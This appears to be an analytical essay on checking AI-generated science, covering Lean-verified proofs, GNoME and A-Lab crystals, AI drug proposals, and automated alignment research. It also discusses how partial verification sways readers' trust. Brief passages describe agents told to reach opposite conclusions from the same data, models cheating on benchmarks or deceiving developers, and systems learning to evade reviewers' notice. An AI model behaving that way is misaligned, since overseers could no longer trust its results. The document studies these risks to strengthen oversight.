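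Even the 42% figure for main results with a Lean version needs some care. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the catalogue, lists the Lean files for each family. In one family of nine manuscripts, four have Lean files, and these files cover supporting lemmas. The survey also names earlier work that those manuscripts should have discussed but did not. For many families, it records only that a Lean file exists, not whether anyone has compiled it.

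Some Lean versions also differ openly from their manuscripts. One of OpenAI's manuscripts requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out this requirement, and *LeanReviewBench* notes that OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. A reader who knows only that the proof compiled can't tell whether such an omission made the theorem more general, by dropping an assumption, or weaker, by dropping a property that a constructed object was supposed to have.

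Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have spared mathematicians some false theorems, but it would not have helped with the writing, which varies widely in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

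### Correct answers to a question nobody asked

A result can be correct and faithful to the wording of a problem but still worthless. Researchers at Google DeepMind encountered this in December 2025, when they ran their mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes the review. Aletheia first filtered its own answers, and mathematicians then graded 200 of those that remained.

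| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 (68.5%) |
| Technically correct, but not a meaningful solution | 50 (25%) |
| Meaningful solution | 13 (6.5%) |

The 50 answers in the middle row typically solved an easy version of the problem that the wording allowed but Erdős could not have meant. Eight of the 13 problems with meaningful solutions had already been solved in the literature, so the database was out of date.

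Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean. If someone had formalised them as written, Lean would have rejected the flawed proofs. But it would have accepted all 63 technically correct ones if the formal statements contained the same loopholes, and only about a fifth of those were useful. Newer systems probably misread fewer problems, but a mathematician who knows the purpose of the question still has to catch the misreadings.

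### Theorems in experimental papers

Outside mathematics, a theorem usually supports a claim about the world, but only if its conditions are true of the world. In the invented antibiotic paper, a theorem puts an upper limit on how often the model will be wrong about new strains. Even if Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement matches the paper exactly, the theorem will still depend on a condition that Lean cannot check, most likely that the new strains come from the same population as the 4,000 in the study.

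Bacteria evolve, and hospitals use different antibiotics, so the condition may be false for the hospitals where doctors want to use the model. The theorem would still be true, but its limit would not apply to those hospitals. To find out whether it applies, someone has to collect strains there and test them in a laboratory.

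## What happens when the real check is an experiment or an expert's judgment?

Outside mathematics and code, a claim can stay unchecked for two reasons. A decisive test may exist but be so slow or expensive that researchers run it on only a few of an AI system's ideas, usually the most promising or convenient ones. Or experts may disagree about what would count as a test, as with many arguments about how future AI systems will behave, in which case more time and money may not settle the question.

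### From predicted crystals to real ones

In November 2023, researchers at Google described GNoME, an AI system that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. They listed 384,870 as stable, meaning that by their calculations the compounds should not break down into others. To find out whether a compound can exist, someone has to make it. *From prediction to realization* (2026), a review of AI in this field, notes that laboratories had made only several hundred of the millions of structures AI had identified.

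The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, tried an easier check. They drew 10 of the 384,870 compounds at random, looked for close relatives among known crystals, and found one for each. The sample is tiny, but because it is random, it can be used to estimate the share of the whole list with a known relative (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%). The several hundred real crystals can't be used this way, because chemists presumably chose compounds they expected to be able to make.

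A predicted compound can still have value when a similar one is already known. But many of GNoME's predicted crystals would probably come out disordered if chemists tried to make them, and the disordered version is often already known. GNoME's calculations apply at absolute zero and give each kind of atom its own place in the crystal, whereas similar atoms tend to mix at random at the temperatures where chemists make these compounds. Also, 41,667 entries (11%) contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Cheetham and Seshadri call the methods promising, but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, realistic and useful.

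Researchers in Berkeley built a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab to test predictions faster. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which the lab mixed, heated and analysed powders with little human help. The numbers here come from the corrected version of the paper.

| Stage | Compounds left |
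|---|---|
| Predicted to be stable or nearly so, and absent from the records the researchers searched | 432 |
| Also stable in air | 146 |
| Ingredients readily available | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 36 |

The A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets (63%), failed with 17, and got inconclusive results for 4. That rate doesn't apply to the full list of 432 candidates, where it could be anywhere from 8%, if the A-Lab could make none of the 375 untested ones, to 96%, if it could make all of them. The true rate is probably in the lower half of that range. If all 286 air-sensitive candidates failed because the robots work in open air, and the 89 without convenient ingredients did as well as the 57 targets, the rate would be 21%.

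Even the 63% depends on counting each target as one attempt. The A-Lab tried several recipes for most targets, and only 30% of its 353 recipes worked.

### Which of the materials were new?

The paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

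The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powder in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software looks for the compounds that best fit the pattern. Different structures can give nearly the same pattern, so even when the pattern matches the target, someone has to rule out the known compounds that could have formed instead. Leeman and colleagues judged that the software had misidentified the vast majority of the products, and that two-thirds were probably known compounds in which the atoms mix.

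The original check for novelty was easy. The researchers took compounds that were marked as theoretical in the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, and removed any that appeared in two collections of published work. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so a search for the ordered version of a material can easily miss a disordered version that chemists have known for years.

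Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and reanalysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand. The reanalysis, which outside reviewers checked, confirmed 36 compounds and was inconclusive for 4. They also acknowledge in the corrected paper that other researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

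The claim that the robots made their targets therefore held up much better than the claim that the targets were new. The two groups still disagree about some of the products, and the reanalysis used the same X-ray data, which can't always distinguish two materials. Szymanski and colleagues also count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues may regard the same powder as an old material. A better X-ray machine wouldn't settle this difference. Leeman and colleagues point out that chemists in different fields may not agree on whether silicon with a few added impurities is a different material from pure silicon.

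(The correction hasn't reached every reader. A summary line in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still reports 41 novel compounds.)

### Drugs that experts picked

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer, a total of 78,200 combinations. They then tested a few of its ideas on cells, including some for acute myeloid leukaemia (a blood cancer) and liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver).

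| What they tested | Number tested | Who chose them | Number that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs from the 30 top-ranked ideas | 5 | Oncologists | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | 3 | Experts in the field | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | Experts in the field | 2 |

Three of the five tested drugs passed, which is encouraging, but the oncologists deserve some of the credit because they favoured drugs that earlier research had already linked to the biology of leukaemia. The share of all 30 ideas that would pass the same test could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 25 untested drugs would pass, to 93%, if all of them would. If a fifth of them would pass, the share is 27%.

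A laboratory that wants to find a drug should test its best candidates first, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale experimental validation is infeasible. Checks that took fewer resources covered more of Co-Scientist's output. The tournament rated hypotheses for 203 research goals, and experts rated the answers for 11. Only the leukaemia and fibrosis projects led to new laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's ideas.

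Another project tested Co-Scientist without running a new experiment, by asking it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers had already discovered the answer but not yet published it, and Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This kind of test only works for questions that someone has already answered.

The laboratory results were mixed for KIRA6, the one success among the drugs without earlier evidence. The compound stopped one type of leukaemia cell from growing at a much lower concentration than it took to affect the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. But for two of the other three leukaemia types, it took about five and ten times the concentration that affected the comparison cells.

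Success in cells may not carry over to patients either. Binimetinib, one of the three successful drugs the oncologists picked, worked at very low concentrations in most of the leukaemia cells. An earlier clinical trial had found that it did little on its own for heavily pretreated patients with certain mutations, so Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients. But the same paper later credits Co-Scientist with identifying frail, heavily pretreated patients as the right group for the drug. The cell tests can't show which proposal is better.

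FutureHouse's Robin, another AI system, proposed 30 existing drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) tested the five drugs Robin ranked highest, then ten from a second round. Robin had suggested measuring how well retinal cells swallow fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. The best drug, ripasudil, increased bead uptake 7.5-fold in the AI's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human's.

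Both analyses found an increase, so the experiment supports the claim that ripasudil makes these cells swallow more. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the effect, and it provides no direct evidence about eyesight. The abstract still describes a "novel treatment" for the disease. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, report that the version published in *Nature* adds validation in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. That is better evidence, but it isn't a trial in patients.

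### Does success in programming carry over to biology?

AI agents have become very good at programming, and many people expect similar progress in biology. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that the comparison fails at verification. A programming agent can run each version of its code within seconds. Every failed test rules out a wrong program, so repeated attempts tend to bring the agent closer to a working one.

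An agent that analyses biological data can also try many analyses quickly, but it usually can't run a new experiment. It can only change which people it includes, what it adjusts for and which statistical model it uses. Each change may produce another plausible explanation, and the existing data doesn't force the agent to give up the wrong ones. Fa and Culjak conclude that its results should count as hypotheses until someone tests them experimentally.

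To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The table shows the estimated change in a 27-point depression score for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood.

| Instruction | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
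|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second agent mainly produced a less precise answer. Still, a reader who saw only one analysis would conclude either that there was "a significant link" or that there was "no evidence of a link", and rerunning the code would reproduce either result.

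The best reply to Fa and Culjak's argument is that AI systems can be given laboratories. They accept this, and expect the problem to last only until agents can design and run their own experiments. This has already begun. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor, which produced a layered material structurally similar to their target.

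The reply is strongest where experiments are short and machines can read the results reliably. The A-Lab carried out 353 experiments in 17 days, far more than a person could have done, but the dispute over its products began with the automated reading of the X-ray patterns. Medicine is harder to speed up because a robot can prepare more dishes of cells but can't make a disease progress faster in trial patients. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, expects testing to remain the bottleneck because laboratories and trials can't easily grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas.

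### Research without an agreed test

For some research, the missing test isn't just expensive. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, has a lot of research of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three ways of judging research:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
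|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improved | Making a model cheat less often on a benchmark |
| Normal science | Compare it with experiments, data and mathematics | Showing that training a model on insecure code makes it misaligned |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Working out how a future AI might come to deceive its developers |

Carlsmith's main contrast is between *empirical* alignment research, which resembles normal science, and *conceptual* alignment research. The difference is how people can evaluate the work, not how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. A claim can also change category. Some ideas about deceptive AI were pure argument when first proposed, but researchers can now test parts of them on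 real models.

AI systems already do well where a score is available. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect safety score each method closed. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But it is partly a conceptual question whether a model with a good score would also be honest in situations that no benchmark covers.

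*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that wrong answers to such questions could make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every experiment in it is right. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot and always fail together, all three will miss it 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. An auditor could rerun all three tests without finding a mistake, because the error would be in the judgment that their failures are independent.

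An audit of conceptual claims would most naturally rely on experts to decide which ones are wrong, but Carlsmith notes that experts disagree even about which existing alignment research is good. Suppose two experts read the same 100 arguments, and one rejects 20 while the other rejects 40. The measured error rate is 20% or 40%, depending on whom the auditor asks. If they both reject 15 of the same arguments, and every verdict they share is correct, the true error rate is between 15% and 45%.

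More experiments on the A-Lab's untested compounds would narrow the range. Here both experts have already read everything, so more checking of the same kind doesn't help. A third expert could break the ties, but the majority could still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned it after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. In conceptual research, by definition, no such experiment is available when people need the answer.

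Expert judgment is still useful despite this. People can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one, and we trust their verdicts. Carlsmith also points out that philosophers often agree on whether a paper is good while disagreeing about its conclusion. An audit could therefore report how many of an AI system's arguments meet the standard of good human work, but not how many have true conclusions, since two excellent papers can reach opposite ones.

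The boundary with ordinary science is also less sharp than it looks in the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual work too. They had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found very different numbers, so someone had to think about what each one meant. In the essay, Carlsmith accepts that scientists must interpret their results, but adds that rival interpretations often make different predictions, which further experiments can test.

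Rewarding an AI system for human approval has the same drawback as selecting it by automatic checks. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the remaining errors will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Two experts might then agree much more often than in the example, but only because the system has learned to avoid the mistakes that either would catch.

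## Does a verified computation make readers trust the interpretation beside it?

Readers who learn that part of a paper passed a check may also trust the unchecked parts more. This extra trust is *credibility spillover*.

A verified computation can make readers trust the interpretation beside it in two ways. They may mistakenly reason that because a number is right, the explanation for it is right too. Or they may form a good impression of the whole paper, including claims unrelated to the number. For example, someone might assume that OpenAI had credited earlier mathematicians properly because Lean had accepted the proofs.

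### A coefficient that reproduces

In a hypothetical study, an AI system compares death rates from bloodstream infections in 200 hospitals. Half the hospitals use a rapid test to find out which antibiotic will work. On average, 12% of patients die in hospitals with the test and 16% in hospitals without it, so a regression gives the test a coefficient of −4 percentage points. Another agent reruns the code on the same data and gets the same coefficient. The paper concludes that the test saves lives.

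The rerun shows that the system did not invent or miscopy the number. It leaves at least four questions open:

- Measurement: the records may include only deaths in hospital. If hospitals with the test send more dying patients to hospices, they will look safer than they are.
- Confounding: hospitals with the test may differ from the others in ways that affect survival.
- Choice of analysis: the system may have tried 20 reasonable analyses and reported the one with the largest effect. The rerun repeats that choice.
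- Scope: all 200 hospitals may be in one rich country. The test would help less where doctors have only one antibiotic to give.

Confounding alone could account for the whole coefficient. Suppose that teaching hospitals have more specialists, and are also more likely to buy the test:

| | Hospitals with the test | Hospitals without it | Death rate, with or without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospitals | 75 | 25 | 10% |
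| Other hospitals | 25 | 75 | 18% |
| Average death rate | 12% | 16% | |

The test makes no difference in either kind of hospital. The 4-point gap arises only because three-quarters of the hospitals with the test are teaching hospitals.

An agent could try other analyses cheaply, and it could compare hospitals of the same type if the data recorded each hospital's type. But rerunning the analysis won't find the patients who died in hospices or show what happens in another country.

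A successful rerun still justifies some extra trust in the interpretation. Suppose a reader thinks the coefficient has a 90% chance of being correct, and the causal explanation has a 40% chance of being right if the coefficient is correct and a 10% chance if it isn't. The explanation then has a 37% chance of being right before the rerun (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) and a 40% chance after the rerun confirms the coefficient. A reader who now puts it at 60% has added 20 points that the rerun doesn't support, unless correct numbers are also a sign of careful work elsewhere in the paper.

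### Unaudited text beside audited accounts

Company reports closely resemble partly checked papers because they combine audited accounts with unaudited material. In an experiment published in 2001, the accounting researcher Frank Hodge gave some investors a company's material on paper and others a web version with links between the audited and unaudited parts. The web group mistook unaudited information for audited information more often than the paper group did, and found the unaudited information more credible. Investors who found it more credible also expected the company to earn more.

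The two groups differed in whether they saw links, but also in whether they read on paper or on a screen, so the links may not explain the whole difference. But a label reading "AUDITED/NOT AUDITED" weakened the effects, which suggests that some investors trusted the unaudited text because they had lost track of what the auditor had examined. That is a simpler error than a bad inference or a vague good impression.

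### Headlines without a warning

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied how marking some items as false affects the unmarked ones. They showed 24 news headlines, half of them true, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw 6 of the 12 false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. They also raised the perceived accuracy of the unmarked ones, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This rise, called the *implied truth effect*, was tiny, at about 0.01, but it was about a third as large as the drop for marked headlines.

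In a second experiment, researchers used a much more visible red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on most of the true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
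| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines, including false ones. With both stamps, they became slightly less willing than people who saw no stamps at all. On these figures, "FALSE" stamps alone would increase the sharing of false headlines overall if fact-checkers stamped fewer than about a third of them. (That assumes the effect on unstamped headlines stays the same when stamps are rarer, and it may well shrink.)

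Trusting the unstamped headlines more was partly reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines each person saw were true, so a missing stamp raised the chance that a headline was true from 50% to 80%. In the group with both stamps, 4 of the 8 unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp was no evidence either way.

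But 38% of the people who saw only "FALSE" stamps said that the unstamped headlines had passed a check, although they had been told that some were unchecked. Among people who saw both stamps, 16% said so.

Readers of an audit that lists only the errors it found are in a similar position to the group with only "FALSE" stamps, and they may take every unlisted claim as confirmed. In the experiment, each false headline had the same chance of getting a stamp, so a missing stamp was informative. If an auditor checks only easy claims, the hard ones can't appear on the list, so their absence is no evidence that they are right.

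The group that saw both stamps is closer to readers of a paper in which some claims are marked as verified. Seeing confirmed headlines did not make this group more willing to share unconfirmed ones, which is evidence against the idea that confirming some claims creates a good impression of the rest. The evidence is weak because the group also saw "FALSE" stamps and the headlines described unrelated events. The claims in a paper have the same author and support one another, so trust may spread between them more easily.

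Research in *Journalism Studies* suggests that warnings and fact-checks may also make accurate news seem less credible (reported in Lubag, 2024, *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*).

### An equation that means nothing

A theorem or a formula might impress readers even if it has no bearing on the paper's conclusion. To test this, *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) recruited 200 people online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one on food sharing among foragers and the other on how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times that made no sense in the abstract.

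Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more than the other one, but this depended on their field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
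| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Having read a lot of research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may protect people, but Eriksson did not test that, and the groups differ in other ways.

The experiment is good evidence that technical material can make a paper more impressive to people who can't judge it. But nobody told participants that the equation was correct, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a check. Biologists might skip a Lean-verified theorem in a biology paper. If they didn't, it could have a larger effect than the equation, because it would come with a real guarantee and most biologists couldn't tell how little that guarantee covers.

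### Badges and preregistration

Some journals put a badge on papers whose authors share their data or materials. Researchers can also *preregister* a study by publishing their plan before collecting data. Neither practice shows that a finding is right, so experiments on these practices indicate whether readers trust results more when they see a sign of good procedure.

*Do Open Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (Schneider, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) compared title pages that displayed badges, title pages showing that the paper had not earned them, and title pages without badges. The published version covers 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Badges affected trust in all three groups. Among the public, though, the evidence did not support the idea that earned badges increased trust compared with no badges, so the difference there presumably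 came from lower trust in papers shown not to have earned them.

Preregistration has had less effect. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (2020), Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues asked 654 psychology researchers to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they trusted the results of a fictional caffeine study. A smaller pilot had found very strong evidence that preregistration raises trust. In the main study, average trust was about 4.9 without preregistration and 5.3 when the author had preregistered a plan, but the evidence was too weak to establish that the difference was real.

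The planned analysis had to exclude 68% of the researchers because they gave wrong answers to questions about what they had just read or had not noticed it. It excluded 89% of those whose text mentioned a posted plan. Field and colleagues think the questions may have been confusing. It's also possible that many readers don't register this kind of information.

Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, first explained the terms and made sure that participants understood them. Participants then read invented criminal cases, each with a summary of a memory study that cast doubt on a witness. They rated their confidence in the study from 0 to 100:

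| Change in the summary | 91 people with doctorates | 89 people without |
|---|---|---|
| From about 10 participants to about 1,000 | 43 to 70 | 53 to 68 |
| From no mention of preregistration to preregistered | 55 to 58 | 60 to 60 |

Sample size made a large difference, and preregistration made little or none. In a separate experiment, people with doctorates rated replications about 5 points higher than original studies, while people without doctorates did not distinguish between them.

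None of these features changed how guilty participants thought the suspect was, and participants with more confidence in the research did not find the suspect less guilty. Trust in a result therefore may not carry over to a conclusion drawn from it. But guilt depends on many facts that a memory study doesn't address, whereas an interpretation in a paper appears right beside the number it explains.

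Other results are mixed. In a German survey of 504 people, Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) found signs that open science practices raise trust, but the signs were less consistent in their experiment with 588 people. The literature review *The societal impact of Open Science* considers that experiment inconclusive, and cites work by Song and colleagues in which Americans found open research more credible. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes an experiment in which information about openness had no effect on trust in psychology, and another in which people trusted psychology less after reading about proposed reforms, possibly because they were surprised that such practices weren't already standard. According to the conference talk *Trust in (open) science* (2025), people say they trust open research more, but in experiments openness did not affect their trust in specific studies.

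A badge seems to raise trust sometimes, usually modestly, and probably only if readers notice and understand it. When a study finds no such effect, its readers aren't necessarily making a mistake. Wiechert and colleagues point out that preregistered findings in psychology have not clearly replicated more often than others.

### An experiment on AI-written papers

None of these experiments used AI-written papers or measured trust in an interpretation beside a verified number. Their results may not carry over, partly because readers may start with less trust in a machine's work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults, although some earlier experiments had found no significant effect.

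A direct test could use AI-written papers with correct numbers. Half of the papers would have a sound interpretation, and half would have one with a serious fault that specialists had planted. Each reviewer would read one paper in one of three versions:

- with no information about checks
- with a note that an independent agent had reproduced all the numbers
- with the same note, and the words "not checked" beside each interpretation

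The organisers would tell all reviewers that, in this collection, the numbers are as likely to be right when the interpretation is faulty as when it is sound. The note would then be no evidence about the interpretation, so any increase in reviewers' confidence it caused would be unjustified.

Reviewers would rate how likely the interpretation is to be right, list any faults, and say which claims they thought someone had checked. The last question would identify reviewers who, like Hodge's investors, had lost track of what was checked. The list of faults matters most in practice, because if reviewers who saw the note missed more planted faults, the spillover would be doing harm. The note could also help, since reviewers who don't have to worry about the numbers have more time for the argument.

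If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 250 reviewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, roughly the size of Eriksson's effect.

Testing AI reviewers would be much cheaper. Someone could rerun Litvak's test with and without a sentence stating that the numbers reproduce, and count the planted errors the systems find each time. A false version of the sentence would be worth testing too. Kong and colleagues warn that automated reviews can be lenient or open to manipulation, so an author might be able to improve a review just by claiming that someone had checked the numbers.

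### Marking what nobody checked

The obvious remedy is to label unchecked claims as unchecked. The best evidence for it is Hodge's experiment, in which a label explicitly identified the unaudited material. The label made readers less likely to overrate that material but didn't eliminate the effect. Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, but they left the unchecked headlines unlabeled, and 16% of people still thought those headlines had passed a check. An explicit "not checked" label might have corrected some of those people.

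Such labels may also lower trust in claims that are right. When both stamps were in use, willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. Readers might likewise trust a sound interpretation in an AI-written paper less if they took "not checked" to mean "doubtful". But if they had been trusting unchecked interpretations too much, a small drop in trust would make their judgments more accurate on average, even though it would also lower trust in the sound ones.

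Labels are also easy to overlook. The red stamps had larger effects than the small notice about disputed headlines, although the questions in the two experiments also differed. A note at the end of a paper listing the checked claims would probably influence readers less than a mark beside each claim.

A label on a checked paper should specify what was checked. "Verified" at the top of the hospital paper would encourage readers to accept its conclusion. A label such as "Coefficient reproduced from the original data and code; causal explanation not checked" would be harder to misread.

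Even that label would not prevent the mistake of inference, because a reader can know that nobody has checked the explanation and still think that a coefficient of −4 proves it. That reader needs to see the death rates for teaching hospitals and other hospitals separately.

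## Can easy checks tell us anything about the hard claims?

Correct numbers in a paper can be a good reason to trust its interpretations more. If the same carelessness causes errors in both, correct numbers are evidence of a careful author, whose interpretations are also more likely to be right.

The best argument for checking the easy claims first is that editors have the resources to do it for every submission, and a failure is usually conclusive about the claim that failed. A failure is also a warning about the rest of the paper. An author who cites a paper that does not exist cannot have read it, and may not have read the real ones either.

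Suppose an editor receives 2,000 AI-written papers, of which 70% are careful and 30% are careless. Of the careful papers, 95% pass the easy checks and 10% have a false main claim. Of the careless papers, 40% pass and 50% have a false main claim. Assume that within each group, papers that pass and papers that fail are equally likely to have a false main claim.

| | Papers | False main claims |
|---|---|---|
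| Careful, pass | 1,330 | 133 |
| Careless, pass | 240 | 120 |
| All that pass | 1,570 | 253 (16%) |
| Careful, fail | 70 | 7 |
| Careless, fail | 360 | 180 |
| All that fail | 430 | 187 (43%) |

Before the easy checks, each paper has a 22% chance of a false main claim. A pass lowers this to 16%, and a failure raises it to 43%. An expert with time to read only 430 papers would find 187 false main claims by reading papers that failed, but about 95 by picking papers at random.

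Even if better easy checks stopped every careless paper, 10% of the remaining papers would still have a false main claim, because careful authors make mistakes too.

### Do cheap warning signs predict deeper problems?

Psychologists have an easy check that needs only a paper's published text. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which typically depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program called statcheck can recalculate it. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the reported p-value is 0.02 but the correct one is 0.083. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05, so this error makes a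 non-significant result appear significant.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of running statcheck on over 250,000 p-values from psychology papers. Half of the papers had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that may have affected the conclusion.

The screening argument works only if errors are concentrated in careless papers, and there is some evidence that they are. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) reports that 14% of the tests it could recalculate were wrong, and that the errors sometimes clustered in a few papers. But nearly two-thirds of the papers with p-values did not report a single test completely enough to recalculate, so they could not be checked this way.

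The best-known case of simple errors leading to the discovery of something worse is the Cornell Food and Brand Lab. *Statistical heartburn* documents a remarkably high number of apparent errors in four of the lab's papers about pizza, and suggests that so many errors in simple statistics might make readers wonder whether the rest of the work was rigorous. Cornell later found that the head of the lab had committed academic misconduct. Simple errors can expose deeper problems, but one notorious case can't establish how often they do.

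Later studies have given little support to another apparent warning sign, authors not sharing their data. A 2011 study of 49 psychology papers found 56% fewer inconsistent p-values when the authors shared their data on request, and no data were shared for any of the seven papers with a conclusion-changing error. Claesen and colleagues reproduced that analysis but found no robust link between data sharing and consistent p-values when they repeated the study on a larger set of papers. Three large studies from 2017 had not found convincing evidence of one either. Claesen and colleagues add that a consistent p-value does not guarantee a sound analysis.

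Rerunning the code has a similar weakness. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles from leading journals. More than 85% of their claims reproduced, but about 25% of the studies contained coding errors. In some, the code mislabelled which observations had received the treatment, and a rerun would faithfully repeat that mistake. The researchers also tested whether results survived other reasonable analyses. They survived about as often whether or not the authors had supplied their raw data or data-cleaning code. (Nearly all the authors had shared at least their cleaned data and main code, so the study can't compare them with authors who share nothing.)

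### What the SCORE programme found

The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018, and put subsets of them through different checks. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the main results:

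| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on the same data | 143 | 74% reproduced at least approximately |
| Try other reasonable analyses of the same data | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Repeat the study with new data | 164 | 49% replicated |

The checks usually get harder from first to last. If carelessness showed up in every check, papers that passed one would tend to pass the others. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three checks. Correlations for other possible signs of credibility were generally weaker, with a median absolute value of 0.08, although the strongest reached 0.55.

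The correlation between passing the easy checks and having a true main claim is 0.27 in the editor's example, which is optimistic compared with SCORE. With a correlation of 0.08, a pass would lower the chance of a false main claim only from 22% to 20%, and a failure would raise it to 28%.

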